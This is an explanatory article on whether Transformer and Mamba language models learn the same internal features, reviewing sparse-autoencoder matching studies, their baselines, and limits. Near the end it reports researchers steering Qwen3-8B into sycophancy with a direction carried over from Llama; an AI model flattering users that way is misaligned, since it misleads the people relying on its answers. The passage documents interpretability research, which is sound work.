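# Do Transformers and Mamba models work alike inside? The evidence for universality across architectures

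## What does it mean to say that a Transformer and a Mamba model work alike?

The universality hypothesis is the claim that different neural networks trained on similar tasks converge on similar features and circuits. A feature is a direction in a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) that responds to one recognisable property of the text, such as a comma or medical vocabulary. A circuit is a set of connected model components that together carry out one identifiable computation. The hypothesis comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's weights and activations to work out what it computes.

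Language models are a good test of the hypothesis because they come in more than one architecture. Most are Transformers, which access all the earlier tokens (words or word fragments) when they predict the next one. Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in *Mamba* (2023), instead stores information about past text in a fixed-size state. In *Towards Universality* (2025), Wang, Ge and colleagues looked inside both kinds of model for shared features, and then for a shared circuit.

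### The hypothesis and its forms

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, stated universality as the last of three speculative claims about neural networks: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Their evidence came from image classifiers. AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, which differ in design, all had units that respond to curves and units that respond to a border between fine and coarse detail. *Zoom In* called this evidence anecdotal and warned that different features can fire on many of the same pictures, as a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would. Ideally, researchers would characterise several features properly, show that those features form in many models, and show that the same weight structure connects them. The warning about different features responding to the same inputs also applies to the Transformer–Mamba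 comparison, because it matches features by correlation.

The answer determines how widely a finding about one model applies. Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality held in its strongest sense, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of features and consult it for each new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to study a handful of socially important models and hope that those models stopped changing every year. The question is pressing for language models because interpretability research has concentrated on Transformers, and a new architecture could make much of that work obsolete or leave it nearly intact.

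Wang and colleagues distinguish four forms of the question:

- *Training.* Do models with different training settings arrive at similar representations?
- *Size.* Do the features and circuits of small models reappear in larger ones?
- *Architecture.* Do models built from different components use similar mechanisms?
- *Language and modality.* Do networks obtain similar knowledge from different languages, or from text and images?

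Evidence about one form of universality does not settle whether the others hold. *PolyPythias* (2025), for example, tests only universality across training runs. It covers ten runs at each of five sizes of one Transformer family, and reports that language modelling stays largely stable from run to run, with some exceptions. Wang and colleagues studied universality across architectures, and expected the models to be somewhere between identical and wholly different. Their comparison also partly tests universality across training runs, because a Mamba model and a Transformer cannot start from the same initial weights.

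### Behaviour, features and algorithm

"Working alike" can mean at least three things. Two models behave the same way if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They have the same features if their activations represent the same properties of the text. They run the same algorithm if they reach the output by the same computational steps. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) calls these functional, representational and algorithmic universality, and adds implementation universality, in which individual components specialise in the same way.

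None of these similarities guarantees the next. Two programs can produce the same sorted list, one by repeatedly swapping neighbours and the other by splitting the list and merging the sorted halves. Two models may both represent "this token follows a comma" but use the information differently. Two models may also run the same algorithm with different components, which is a real possibility when one has attention heads and the other has none. Feature matching and circuit tracing therefore test different kinds of similarity, and good benchmark scores don't establish either.

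### How a Transformer moves information between tokens

A Transformer keeps a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

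Only attention heads carry information from one position to another. At every position $j$ a head computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ from the residual stream, and at the current position $i$ it computes a query $q_i$. It then compares the query with the keys of the current and all earlier positions:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

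Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The weights $A_{ij}$ determine which positions the head takes information from, while the value and output matrices determine what information it takes and how it writes it to the output. Because these are separable, a researcher can inspect a head's attention weights, find for instance that it always attends to the previous token, and give the head a name.

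The other main component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. The intermediate numbers are the MLP neurons, which were the natural unit to study in early work on universality.

Attention takes more memory as the text gets longer, because a Transformer stores keys and values for the whole text so far. In Gu and Dao's phrase, it "does not compress context at all".

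### How a Mamba block does it

Mamba also has a residual stream, and each of its blocks also reads from it and adds back to it. What happens in between is different. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, with $r_i$ for the residual stream at token $i$, a block begins by projecting the stream into a working vector:

$$x_i = W_{in}\, r_i$$

The short convolution then mixes the token with the few tokens just before it. In the paper's diagram, the window covers the current position and the three before it. SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function.

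$$c_i = \mathrm{SiLU}\big(\mathrm{Conv1D}(x_i, x_{i-1}, \dots, x_{i-d_{conv}+1})\big)$$

The result updates the SSM state $h$, the fixed-size memory that the block hands on from token to token (SSM stands for state space model, the family to which Mamba belongs):

$$h_i = F_a(c_i)\, h_{i-1} + F_b(c_i)$$

$F_a$ sets how much of the old state is kept, and $F_b$ sets what the block writes into it. Both depend on the current input. Gu and Dao call this dependence selection, and earlier models in the family lacked it. They give a simplified case: $h_i = (1-g)\,h_{i-1} + g\,x_i$, where the input determines $g$. The state barely changes when $g$ is near 0, and the current input replaces almost all of it when $g$ is near 1.

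The block then reads from the state:

$$s_i = h_i\,(W_c c_i) + W_d\, c_i$$

The term $W_c c_i$ picks out what to retrieve, somewhat as a query does in attention, while $W_d c_i$ passes the current input straight through. Meanwhile a gate, computed from the residual stream at this position alone, scales the result up or down before it goes back:

$$g_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_g\, r_i), \qquad r_i^{\text{new}} = r_i + W_o\,(s_i \cdot g_i)$$

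(This $g_i$ is different from the $g$ in the simplified case.) Information can therefore pass between tokens by two routes, the convolution over short distances and the SSM state over any distance.

A toy experiment suggests that the convolution is more important than it looks. *From Markov to Laplace* (Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on random sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one or few before it. The best way to predict the next symbol is to count what has followed the current context so far. When there are two possible symbols, the ideal probability that $j$ comes next is $(n_j+\beta)/(n+2\beta)$, where $n$ is the number of earlier occurrences of the context, $n_j$ is the number of times $j$ followed it, and $\beta$ is a smoothing constant. A single layer of Mamba-2, a later variant of Mamba, learned this rule closely, but failed when its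 convolution was removed. A Transformer needed two layers and matched the rule a little less closely. The two models behaved almost the same way, but with different mechanisms and different numbers of layers.

### Why the parts do not line up

Nothing in a Mamba block compares one token directly with another, so there are no attention heads to inspect. One qualification is necessary. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unrolled the state update and showed that the influence of token $j$ on token $i$ in one channel of the state space layer is

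$$\tilde{\alpha}_{ij} = C_i \left(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} \bar{A}_k\right) \bar{B}_j$$

where $\bar{B}_j$ sets how strongly token $j$ enters the state, each $\bar{A}_k$ is the decay at a later token, and $C_i$ is the readout. This forms a table of weights much like an attention pattern. But it has no softmax, and the weight depends on every token between $j$ and $i$, since each can erase part of the memory. There are also far too many such tables to treat as heads. In the small vision models that Ali and colleagues use as an example, a Transformer layer has 3 heads where a Mamba layer has 384 channels, each of which produces several tables.

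MLP neurons have no clear equivalent in Mamba either. Gu and Dao combined token mixing and the MLP's work in one repeated block, and two of these blocks have about as many parameters as one Transformer layer. The nearest candidates for neurons are the gate values, but these only scale the output from the SSM state.

The residual stream is the part that both architectures do share, and one early attempt to carry Transformer tools across relied mainly on it. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three Transformer methods on Mamba and, for some of the tests, on RWKV, another architecture with a fixed-size memory:

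- *Steering* adds a vector to the residual stream to make a behaviour more or less likely. It worked moderately. The largest shift in a Mamba model of 2.8 billion parameters was 0.15 in the probability of the target answer, against 0.2 in a comparable Transformer, and several behaviours hardly moved in either.
- *The tuned lens* reads a provisional next-token prediction out of each layer. In Mamba, as in Transformers, the predictions improved steadily with depth.
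- *Probing* looks for knowledge that a model does not express. The researchers trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and simple linear probes still recovered the right answer from the activations.

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse the tools, but they are weak evidence on whether the models hold the same features, because a steering vector can work in two models that represent a behaviour quite differently. They also don't explain how the SSM state stores and updates information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists this among the questions that Transformer research has not addressed.

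### Finding a unit to compare

Even between Transformers, neurons turned out to be a poor unit of comparison. Gurnee and colleagues took GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting point, five at each of two sizes, and correlated the activations of every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens. For each neuron, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each other model, then subtracted the highest correlation found after randomly rotating the neurons, to allow for chance. They counted a neuron as universal if the difference, averaged over the other models, exceeded 0.5. Only 1 to 5% of neurons passed. In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 did.

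The few neurons that passed usually had a clear meaning, such as a particular letter or a medical context. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up on five GPT-2 models, reports that disabling such neurons makes predictions significantly worse. The low count could mean that networks mostly learn different things, or that they learn similar things but spread them differently over their neurons.

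There is good reason to suspect the latter. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one in an image model that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that involves many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those directions. It is a small network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes how strongly each feature $i$ is present in a vector $x$, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from those strengths:

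$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{enc}_i \cdot x + b^{enc}_i), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{dec}_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either absent or present to some positive degree. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty (an L1 penalty, the sum of the feature strengths times a constant $\lambda$):

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(x)$$

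Without the sparsity penalty, an SAE with more features than its input has numbers could simply copy that input, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) points out. Wang and colleagues used dictionaries of 24,576 features for vectors of 768 numbers. Each active feature adds to the penalty, so the SAE has to reconstruct each vector from a handful of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) presents this as a search for the hidden ingredients of the activations, on the assumption that each activation really is a sparse mixture.

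An SAE is useful for comparing architectures because it needs only vectors. Both models have a residual stream to take these vectors from, and the procedure is the same whether attention heads or an SSM state produced them.

### The two models

Wang and colleagues worked mainly with two small public models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Pythia-160M is one of a family of Transformers that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) built for research on how language models develop. Mamba-130M is one of the models that Gu and Dao released.

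| | Pythia-160M | Mamba-130M |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 24 |
| Width of residual stream | 768 | 768 |
| Attention heads per layer | 12 | none |
| Training text | the Pile, about 300 billion tokens | the same |
| Tokenizer | GPT-NeoX | the same |
| Length of training passages | 2,048 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Task | predict the next token | the same |
| Matrices for reading in and predicting tokens | two separate ones | one for both |

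Researchers need the common tokenizer to line the models up token by token and check whether two features fire in the same places. The common training text matters more for interpreting the results. If features match, that shows these features survive a change of architecture when the text and task stay fixed, but not that they would survive a change of corpus or language. Some of the agreement may also reflect regularities of the Pile that any competent model would pick up. Because these conditions favour a match, failing to find one would have been strong evidence against the hypothesis.

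Gu and Dao report that Mamba-130M outperforms Pythia-160M by about four points on average across their benchmarks. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, Mamba is correct 44.3% of the time, against 33.0% for Pythia. Some of the internal differences between the two models may therefore come from Mamba having learned more, rather than from the use of attention or state.

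## Do the two models contain the same features?

Wang and colleagues trained a separate SAE on the residual stream after each layer, 12 for Pythia and 24 for Mamba. Each SAE had 24,576 features, which gave 294,912 Pythia features and 589,824 Mamba features to compare. They ran both models on 1 million tokens from SlimPajama, a public text collection, and recorded how strongly each feature activated on each token.

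This gives every feature a list of 1 million numbers, most of them zero. The models share a tokenizer, so any two lists line up token by token, and the researchers could correlate them. Comparing the feature directions directly would not have worked, because the 768 numbers in one model's residual stream have no fixed relation to the 768 numbers in the other's.

### How the matching works

For each Pythia feature, the researchers looked for the Mamba feature, in any layer, whose list correlated best with it. Wang and colleagues call the result the feature's max pairwise Pearson correlation, or MPPC. For Pythia feature $i$, with sums running over the tokens $t$, it is

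$$\mathrm{MPPC}_i = \max_j \frac{\sum_t (p_{i,t}-\bar p_i)(m_{j,t}-\bar m_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (p_{i,t}-\bar p_i)^2 \, \sum_t (m_{j,t}-\bar m_j)^2}}$$

Here $p_{i,t}$ is the strength of Pythia feature $i$ at token $t$, $m_{j,t}$ is the strength of Mamba feature $j$ at the same token, and a bar marks a feature's mean strength over all tokens. The fraction is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the two features' strengths have an exact increasing linear relation and around 0 when they have no linear relation.

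Take an invented text of six tokens, a Pythia feature that responds to commas, and two candidates in Mamba:

| Token | Pythia feature | Mamba feature A | Mamba feature B |
|---|---|---|---|
| apples | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| , | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| pears | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| , | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| figs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| . | 0 | 0 | 2 |

All three columns have a mean of 1. After subtracting it, the squares in each column add up to 14, 12 and 6. The products of the Pythia column with A add up to 12, and those with B add up to 6. The correlations are therefore

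$$\frac{12}{\sqrt{14\cdot 12}} \approx 0.93 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{6}{\sqrt{14\cdot 6}} \approx 0.65$$

A is the better match, so the MPPC of the Pythia feature is 0.93.

Feature A responds to exactly the same tokens as the Pythia feature, but it scores below 1 because it responds equally strongly to the two commas and the Pythia feature does not. Making A ten times as strong on every token would not change the score, but a difference in relative strength lowers it. This is one reason features with a complex meaning tend to score lower than simple ones. Several Pythia features can also have the same Mamba feature as their best match.

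### Baselines and skylines

The best of nearly 590,000 correlations would be above zero even if the two models had nothing in common, and the sparsity of SAE features can raise it further. To estimate how high the scores could be by chance, Wang and colleagues matched the Pythia features against random SAEs with as many features as the Mamba SAEs and the same sparsity. They did this 16 times and fitted a normal distribution to the 16 mean scores. By that estimate, a random SAE would produce a mean above 0.196 less than 1% of the time.

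A perfect score of 1 is also unrealistic, because retraining a language model or an SAE produces a different result. The researchers therefore added two skylines, which are comparisons with fewer differences between the two sides. The first compared the Pythia features with those of a model seed variant, a second Pythia with different starting weights and a different order of training data. The second used another set of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model, so only the SAE training differed.

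| Pythia features matched against | Mean MPPC |
|---|---|
| Random SAEs | 99th percentile: 0.196 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Another Pythia (model seed variant) | 0.725 |
| The same Pythia, new SAEs (SAE seed variant) | 0.806 |

These figures come from the published conference paper. The 2024 preprint by Wang and colleagues gave 0.74, 0.76 and 0.81 for the last three rows, measured on text from OpenWebText.

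Mamba's score is far above chance and only a little below that of the model seed variant, a second Pythia trained from a different random seed. Mamba's margin over the 0.196 threshold is about 92% of that variant's margin.

The score of 0.725 is itself modest for two copies of one design, but two training runs of a Transformer also behave noticeably differently. *PolyPythias* compared different runs' answers to multiple-choice questions. By the end of training, agreement with the original run was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, even though overall accuracy hardly changed between runs.

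Wang and colleagues also compared the models without SAEs, matching Pythia's MLP neurons against Mamba's activations after the SiLU function. The mean score was 0.291, against 0.078 for a random baseline, and fewer than 15% of neurons scored above 0.4. So the neurons have something in common, but they match much less closely than the SAE features do.

### How the scores are spread

Scores vary widely around the average of 0.681. Over 55% of Pythia features score above 0.7 against Mamba, and over 25% score above 0.95. The near-perfect matches are mostly very simple features, such as ones that respond to a single token.

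To isolate the effect of architecture, Wang and colleagues took each Pythia feature's score against Mamba and subtracted its score against the second Pythia. The two scores were within 0.05 of each other for more than 60% of features, and the difference lay between −0.23 and 0.07 for 90%. This range extends much further below zero than above it, which suggests that most features match almost as well in Mamba as in the second Pythia, but a minority match much less well.

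The researchers describe the 60% as features that are consistently present after the change of architecture, but it is better understood as the share of features for which changing the architecture makes little difference beyond retraining. Their description fits a feature that scores 0.95 in both comparisons, but a feature that scores 0.15 in both also has a difference of zero, even though it has no good match in either model.

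### Matches at similar depths

The search covered all of Mamba's layers at once, so it did not favour a match at any particular depth. Even so, a feature in layer $l$ of Pythia's 12 layers most often had its best match around layer $2l$ of Mamba's 24. Gurnee and colleagues had found something similar for neurons in Transformers, where universal neurons tended to sit in nearby layers of different models.

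Pythia's last layer did not fit the pattern. Wang and colleagues suggest that the residual stream there is so different that the SAE is of lower quality. The pattern also holds slightly less well when they match features from Mamba to Pythia. Mamba's first seven layers tend to match Pythia's first three, while strict proportion would predict only six. The researchers attribute the extra layer to simple features taking up a larger share of Mamba's layers than of Pythia's.

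Scores also fall with depth. When the researchers divided Pythia's layers into four groups of three, each deeper group scored lower than the one before, which fits their finding that features grow more complex in later layers.

The depth pattern makes the feature matches more credible, because accidental correlations would not be expected to line up by layer. Wang and colleagues also take it as support for a broader conjecture, that language models share one general layout, spread over however many layers they have. The evidence for that conjecture is weaker, because the early layers of any language model are close to the input tokens and the late layers are close to the prediction, which alone would produce some agreement in depth.

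### How much does the architecture cost?

Each comparison includes the differences in the one before it and adds another. New SAEs on the same Pythia change only the SAE training. A second Pythia changes the SAEs and the training of the language model, and Mamba changes both of these and the architecture. Subtracting each mean from the previous one gives a rough cost for each change. Wang and colleagues ran the same comparisons on models with 2.8 billion parameters, so the subtraction is possible at two sizes:

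| Change | Small models | 2.8B models |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the SAE | 1 − 0.806 = 0.194 | 1 − 0.878 = 0.122 |
| Retraining the language model | 0.806 − 0.725 = 0.081 | 0.878 − 0.847 = 0.031 |
| Changing the architecture | 0.725 − 0.681 = 0.044 | 0.847 − 0.792 = 0.055 |

In the small models, the difference in architecture accounts for the smallest part of the shortfall from a perfect score, about 14%. Retraining the SAE accounts for about 61%, so most of the shortfall would remain if Pythia's features were compared with those found by a second set of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model.

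These drops don't strictly separate the effects of each change. The effects can overlap, because if a feature already scores badly when only the SAE changes, later changes can't lower its score much further. The comparisons also use different numbers of candidates. A Pythia feature has 589,824 possible matches in Mamba but only 294,912 in a second Pythia, and a larger pool can raise the maximum score but never lower it. The measured drop may therefore understate the effect of changing the architecture.

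The last step also reflects more than the architecture, since the two models differ in their token matrices and in how well they predict text. The 0.725 comes from a single extra Pythia, so there is no estimate of how much it would vary with another seed. An unusual run is not very likely at this size, though, because *PolyPythias* identified only two outliers by accuracy among its fifty runs, both in the 410M models.

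### The larger models

All three scores are higher at 2.8 billion parameters, but the order of the last two drops is reversed. Changing the architecture lowers the score by 0.055, and retraining the model lowers it by only 0.031. Taken at face value, this would mean that architecture matters more than the random seed in larger models.

The comparison model may not be a proper seed variant, though. Wang and colleagues used Pythia-2.8B-v0, which belongs to a preliminary release that the developers later replaced. Biderman and colleagues list what they changed between the two releases:

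- They gave all models the same batch size, which affected the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models.
- They made the learning rate decay in the same way for all models, which affected the 6.9B and 12B models.
- They saved more checkpoints early in training.
- They adopted Flash Attention, a faster way of computing attention.

Only the last two apply at 2.8B. The model card for *pythia-12b-deduped-v0* from EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, confirms that the preliminary 2.8B model already used the later batch size of 2 million tokens. Biderman and colleagues mention no new random seed. The cards for that model and for *Pythia-2.8B* state that all sizes in the suite saw exactly the same data in the same order.

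If both releases used the same starting weights and data order, the two 2.8B runs would differ only through small numerical effects. They would then probably be more alike than two runs with different seeds, so 0.847 would be too high as a skyline. Some of the 0.055 that the table attributes to architecture would be due to retraining. A better comparison would need a new training run, because *PolyPythias* has extra seeds only for models up to 410M.

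The distance from the SAE seed variant to Mamba avoids the problem because it does not depend on the v0 model. It includes the effects of both retraining and architecture, and is 0.125 for the small models and 0.086 for the large ones. By this measure, the match between architectures is no weaker at the larger size, however much each effect contributes.

### Other settings

Wang and colleagues repeated the small-model experiment with other SAE settings and other text. One alternative replaced the standard SAEs, which rely on a sparsity penalty, with TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features at each token.

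| Setting | SAE seed variant | Model seed variant | Mamba | Drop from architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.806 | 0.725 | 0.681 | 0.044 |
| Half the sparsity penalty | 0.800 | 0.717 | 0.673 | 0.044 |
| Double the sparsity penalty | 0.833 | 0.766 | 0.720 | 0.046 |
| Twice as many features | 0.795 | 0.733 | 0.701 | 0.032 |
| TopK SAEs | 0.726 | 0.680 | 0.643 | 0.037 |
| Code from GitHub | 0.806 | 0.782 | 0.745 | 0.037 |

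The Mamba score ranges from 0.643 to 0.745, so the 0.681 figure depends as much on the SAEs and the text as on the two models. TopK SAEs, which the researchers describe as the more capable type, give the lowest scores in every column. The gap between Mamba and the second Pythia varies much less, from 0.032 to 0.046, so it is the more dependable result.

On code, as in the 2.8B models, changing the architecture lowers the score more than retraining does (0.037 against 0.024). The SAE seed variant's score on code matches its score in the main experiment to three decimals. That could be a coincidence or a copying error, and if it is an error, the 0.024 is wrong.

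The mean MPPC also depends on the direction of matching. Matching each Mamba feature to its closest Pythia feature gives a mean of 0.74, compared with 0.68 in the original direction. That is also higher than the scores between the two Pythias, which are 0.72 in one direction and 0.71 in the other. Mamba is very unlikely to be more similar to Pythia than another Pythia is, and Wang and colleagues attribute the higher score mainly to Mamba's larger share of simple features, which are easier to match. The mean therefore depends on the mix of features in the starting model, so two means are comparable only when they start from the same set of features.

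The weakest results come from a third architecture, RWKV, in a version with 169 million parameters:

| Features from | Best match in | Mean MPPC |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | RWKV | 0.61 |
| RWKV | Pythia | 0.49 |
| Mamba | RWKV | 0.71 |
| RWKV | Mamba | 0.55 |

The conference paper presents these scores as further evidence that the approach generalises. They are well above the chance level in the main experiment, but 0.49 is far below 0.74, and a reader who saw only the Mamba results would expect a closer match. Wang and colleagues were more careful in their preprint, where they wrote that SAE training or unknown factors might explain the lower RWKV scores and declined to conclude that Mamba resembles a Transformer more than RWKV does.

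In the table, RWKV's features match poorly in both of the other models, while Pythia's and Mamba's features have better matches in RWKV. We would expect this if the RWKV SAEs had produced many features that correspond to nothing in particular, but also if RWKV had many features of its own. Training a second set of SAEs on the same RWKV model would help distinguish these explanations. If the second set's features failed to match the first's, the SAEs would be the more likely cause.

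## Could the match come from the method and not the models?

RWKV's low scores may be due more to its SAEs than to the model itself. Mamba's high scores raise the opposite worry, that the method makes Mamba and the Transformer look more alike than they are. Most of the agreement could come from very simple features, or from both models processing the same text. SAE features also change from one training run to the next, and two features that fire on the same tokens may still have different functions.

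### Simple features get the highest scores

Wang and colleagues read through many matched pairs and found that the score depends heavily on how complex the features are:

| MPPC | What the features are usually like |
|---|---|
| Close to 1 | Respond to a single token, such as a word, prefix, digit or punctuation mark |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | More complex, often with a common theme but different strengths on particular examples |
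| Below 0.2 | Mostly no recognisable pattern |

Two features for the phrase "more or less" have a correlation of 0.830. A Pythia feature for certain kinds of intellectual work, such as a hymn or a treatise, has a correlation of only 0.355 with its best match, which responds to long words connected with books, videos and events. The correlation doesn't show whether the features in this second pair are versions of one concept that respond most strongly to different examples, or two concepts that happen to overlap.

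The researchers reply that subtracting each feature's score against the second Pythia also removes much of the effect of complexity, because a complex feature should score low in both comparisons. To check whether complexity lowers scores, they showed GPT-4o the ten passages that activated each feature most strongly and had it rate the feature's complexity from 1 (simplest) to 4. Simpler features scored higher against both Mamba and the second Pythia.

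GPT-4o's ratings agree only weakly with those of human experts. The experts rated 64 of the features for complexity, and the two sets of ratings had an R² of 0.29, so one accounts for only 29% of the variation in the other. They also rated 32 features for monosemanticity, or whether a feature responds to one consistent thing, and there the R² was 0.17. This weakens the evidence for the link between complexity and score, but it doesn't affect the subtraction, which doesn't use the ratings.

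A more serious limitation is that Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature specific to one architecture. A low score can mean that the other model lacks the feature, that the feature is complex, or that it is noise from training. Their failure to find Mamba-only or Pythia-only features is therefore not evidence that none exist. The paper doesn't identify the best candidates, which would be features that match well in the second Pythia but poorly in Mamba, since neither complexity nor noise easily explains that combination.

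### SAEs trained on the same model disagree

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

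By this test, two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight, and some of these had clear meanings. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up a model's activations in a useful way, but does not give a definitive list of the features the model uses.

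This variability makes matches harder to find, so it can't easily explain a high score between Pythia and Mamba. It does make low scores hard to interpret.

Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs with an L1 penalty, the type used in the main Pythia–Mamba experiment, agree more across seeds than TopK SAEs do. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on one layer of GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They called a feature stable if a close match appeared in at least 95% of the other training runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%.

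| SAE type | Active features per token | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with L1 penalty | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |

The L1 features are much more reproducible, but they capture less of the activations. This pattern is consistent with the lower scores Wang and colleagues got when they switched to TopK.

Features that fail to reappear also seem to matter less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable and unstable TopK features, taking four times as many unstable ones because those fire less often. Removing the stable features still worsened both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions far more.

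Unstable features more often respond to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro", while stable ones more often respond to phrases or grammatical roles. Individual unstable features differ between runs, but together they occupy much the same part of the activation space. Two SAEs can therefore divide the same information differently, and a feature without a match may represent something the other model also has.

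The SAE skyline answers much of this objection, because it already includes the variation between SAE seeds. It has three gaps, though:

- *Mamba's SAEs.* The skyline repeats the SAE training for Pythia only. If Mamba's features are less reproducible than Pythia's, some of the apparent effect of architecture is really SAE noise.
- *Amount of training.* Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. In one set of tests on Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matching features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, while reconstruction needed much less data to come close to the reference. SAEs can therefore reconstruct activations well before their features have settled. Wang and colleagues don't give the number of tokens they used.
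- *Missing features.* An SAE finds only some of a model's features. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rare ones it misses may differ more between architectures.

### Would untrained models match as well?

Both models received the same tokens, and this alone could produce some matches. Even before training, a model gives each token its own random vector, which stays in the residual stream as later layers add to it. An opening bracket always starts as the same vector, so an SAE could learn a feature for opening brackets even if the model had learned nothing. If this happened in an untrained Pythia and an untrained Mamba, the two features' correlation would be close to 1.

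The random baseline doesn't test this possibility, because it randomises the SAE and not the language model. A random SAE has not learned to pick out brackets or anything else. Its low scores rule out chance as the cause of the match, but they don't show what a trained SAE would find in an untrained model.

Comparing Mamba with the second Pythia doesn't answer the question either, because the second Pythia also processed the same tokens. If the text produced most of the agreement, both scores would be high and the gap between them would be small, which is what Wang and colleagues found. They did not run the direct test, which would be to give both architectures random weights, train SAEs on each and match the features.

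The closest evidence comes from work on single Transformers. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Transformers with random weights. According to Gerasimov and colleagues' summary, the features could still receive plausible automatic explanations, so a plausible explanation of a feature does not prove that the model learned it.

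Gerasimov and colleagues then tested whether such features are reproducible. They trained SAEs with the same settings on a normal GPT-2 and on one with random weights. Explanation scores could be high for the random model too, but most of its features did not reappear when the SAE seed changed, while a large share of the trained model's features did. Training therefore seems to give a model directions that independent SAEs can find again.

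This result makes it less likely that shared input explains all of the similarity, because Pythia's features matched well across SAE seeds. But the experiment compared the directions of features within one untrained model, and did not test whether features in two untrained models fire on the same tokens. Features with different directions can still fire on many of the same tokens, so two untrained models might score well above 0.196.

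The objection applies much more to some features than to others. A model with random weights would treat "hymn" and "treatise" alike only by chance, so a match between features for intellectual works would be hard to explain without learning. A match between two bracket features can be explained without it. The doubt is therefore greatest for the features with the highest scores, including most of the 25% that score above 0.95.

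### Features that fire together may do different jobs

Two models can represent the same property but use it differently, and a correlation between their features doesn't reveal the difference. One model might use a feature for an opening quotation mark to predict a capital letter, while the other uses it to track that the quotation still has to close.

To find out, researchers would have to change each feature and compare the effects on the models' outputs. Wang and colleagues did not do this for their matched features. Their causal tests were on the circuits for induction and one other task.

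Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, did test the effects of shared features, but between Transformers. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE trained on two models at once, so that each shared feature has one direction in the first model and another in the second. The researchers trained one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and then tried to carry a behaviour from one model to the other:

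1. They found a direction in Llama that makes it sycophantic, without using the crosscoder.
2. They picked out the shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it.
3. They averaged the Qwen directions of those features, giving more weight to the more similar ones.
4. They added the result to Qwen's activations, and Qwen became sycophantic in a very similar way.

This suggests that matched features can have similar effects as well as similar firing patterns. The crosscoder also found differences, including a Qwen feature that controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. These differences probably come from the models' training data rather than their design. Despite the paper's title, its other pair of models are also both Transformers, so the result doesn't show that features would transfer to Mamba.

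A standard crosscoder favours shared features, because a feature that helps to reconstruct both models reduces the training error more than a feature that helps with only one. To counter this, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for each model. On artificial data where they knew the right answer, their version found more of the features unique to one model, but generally produced more false positives. Wang and colleagues warn that a crosscoder can also err in the other direction, splitting one concept into two because the models respond most strongly to different examples.

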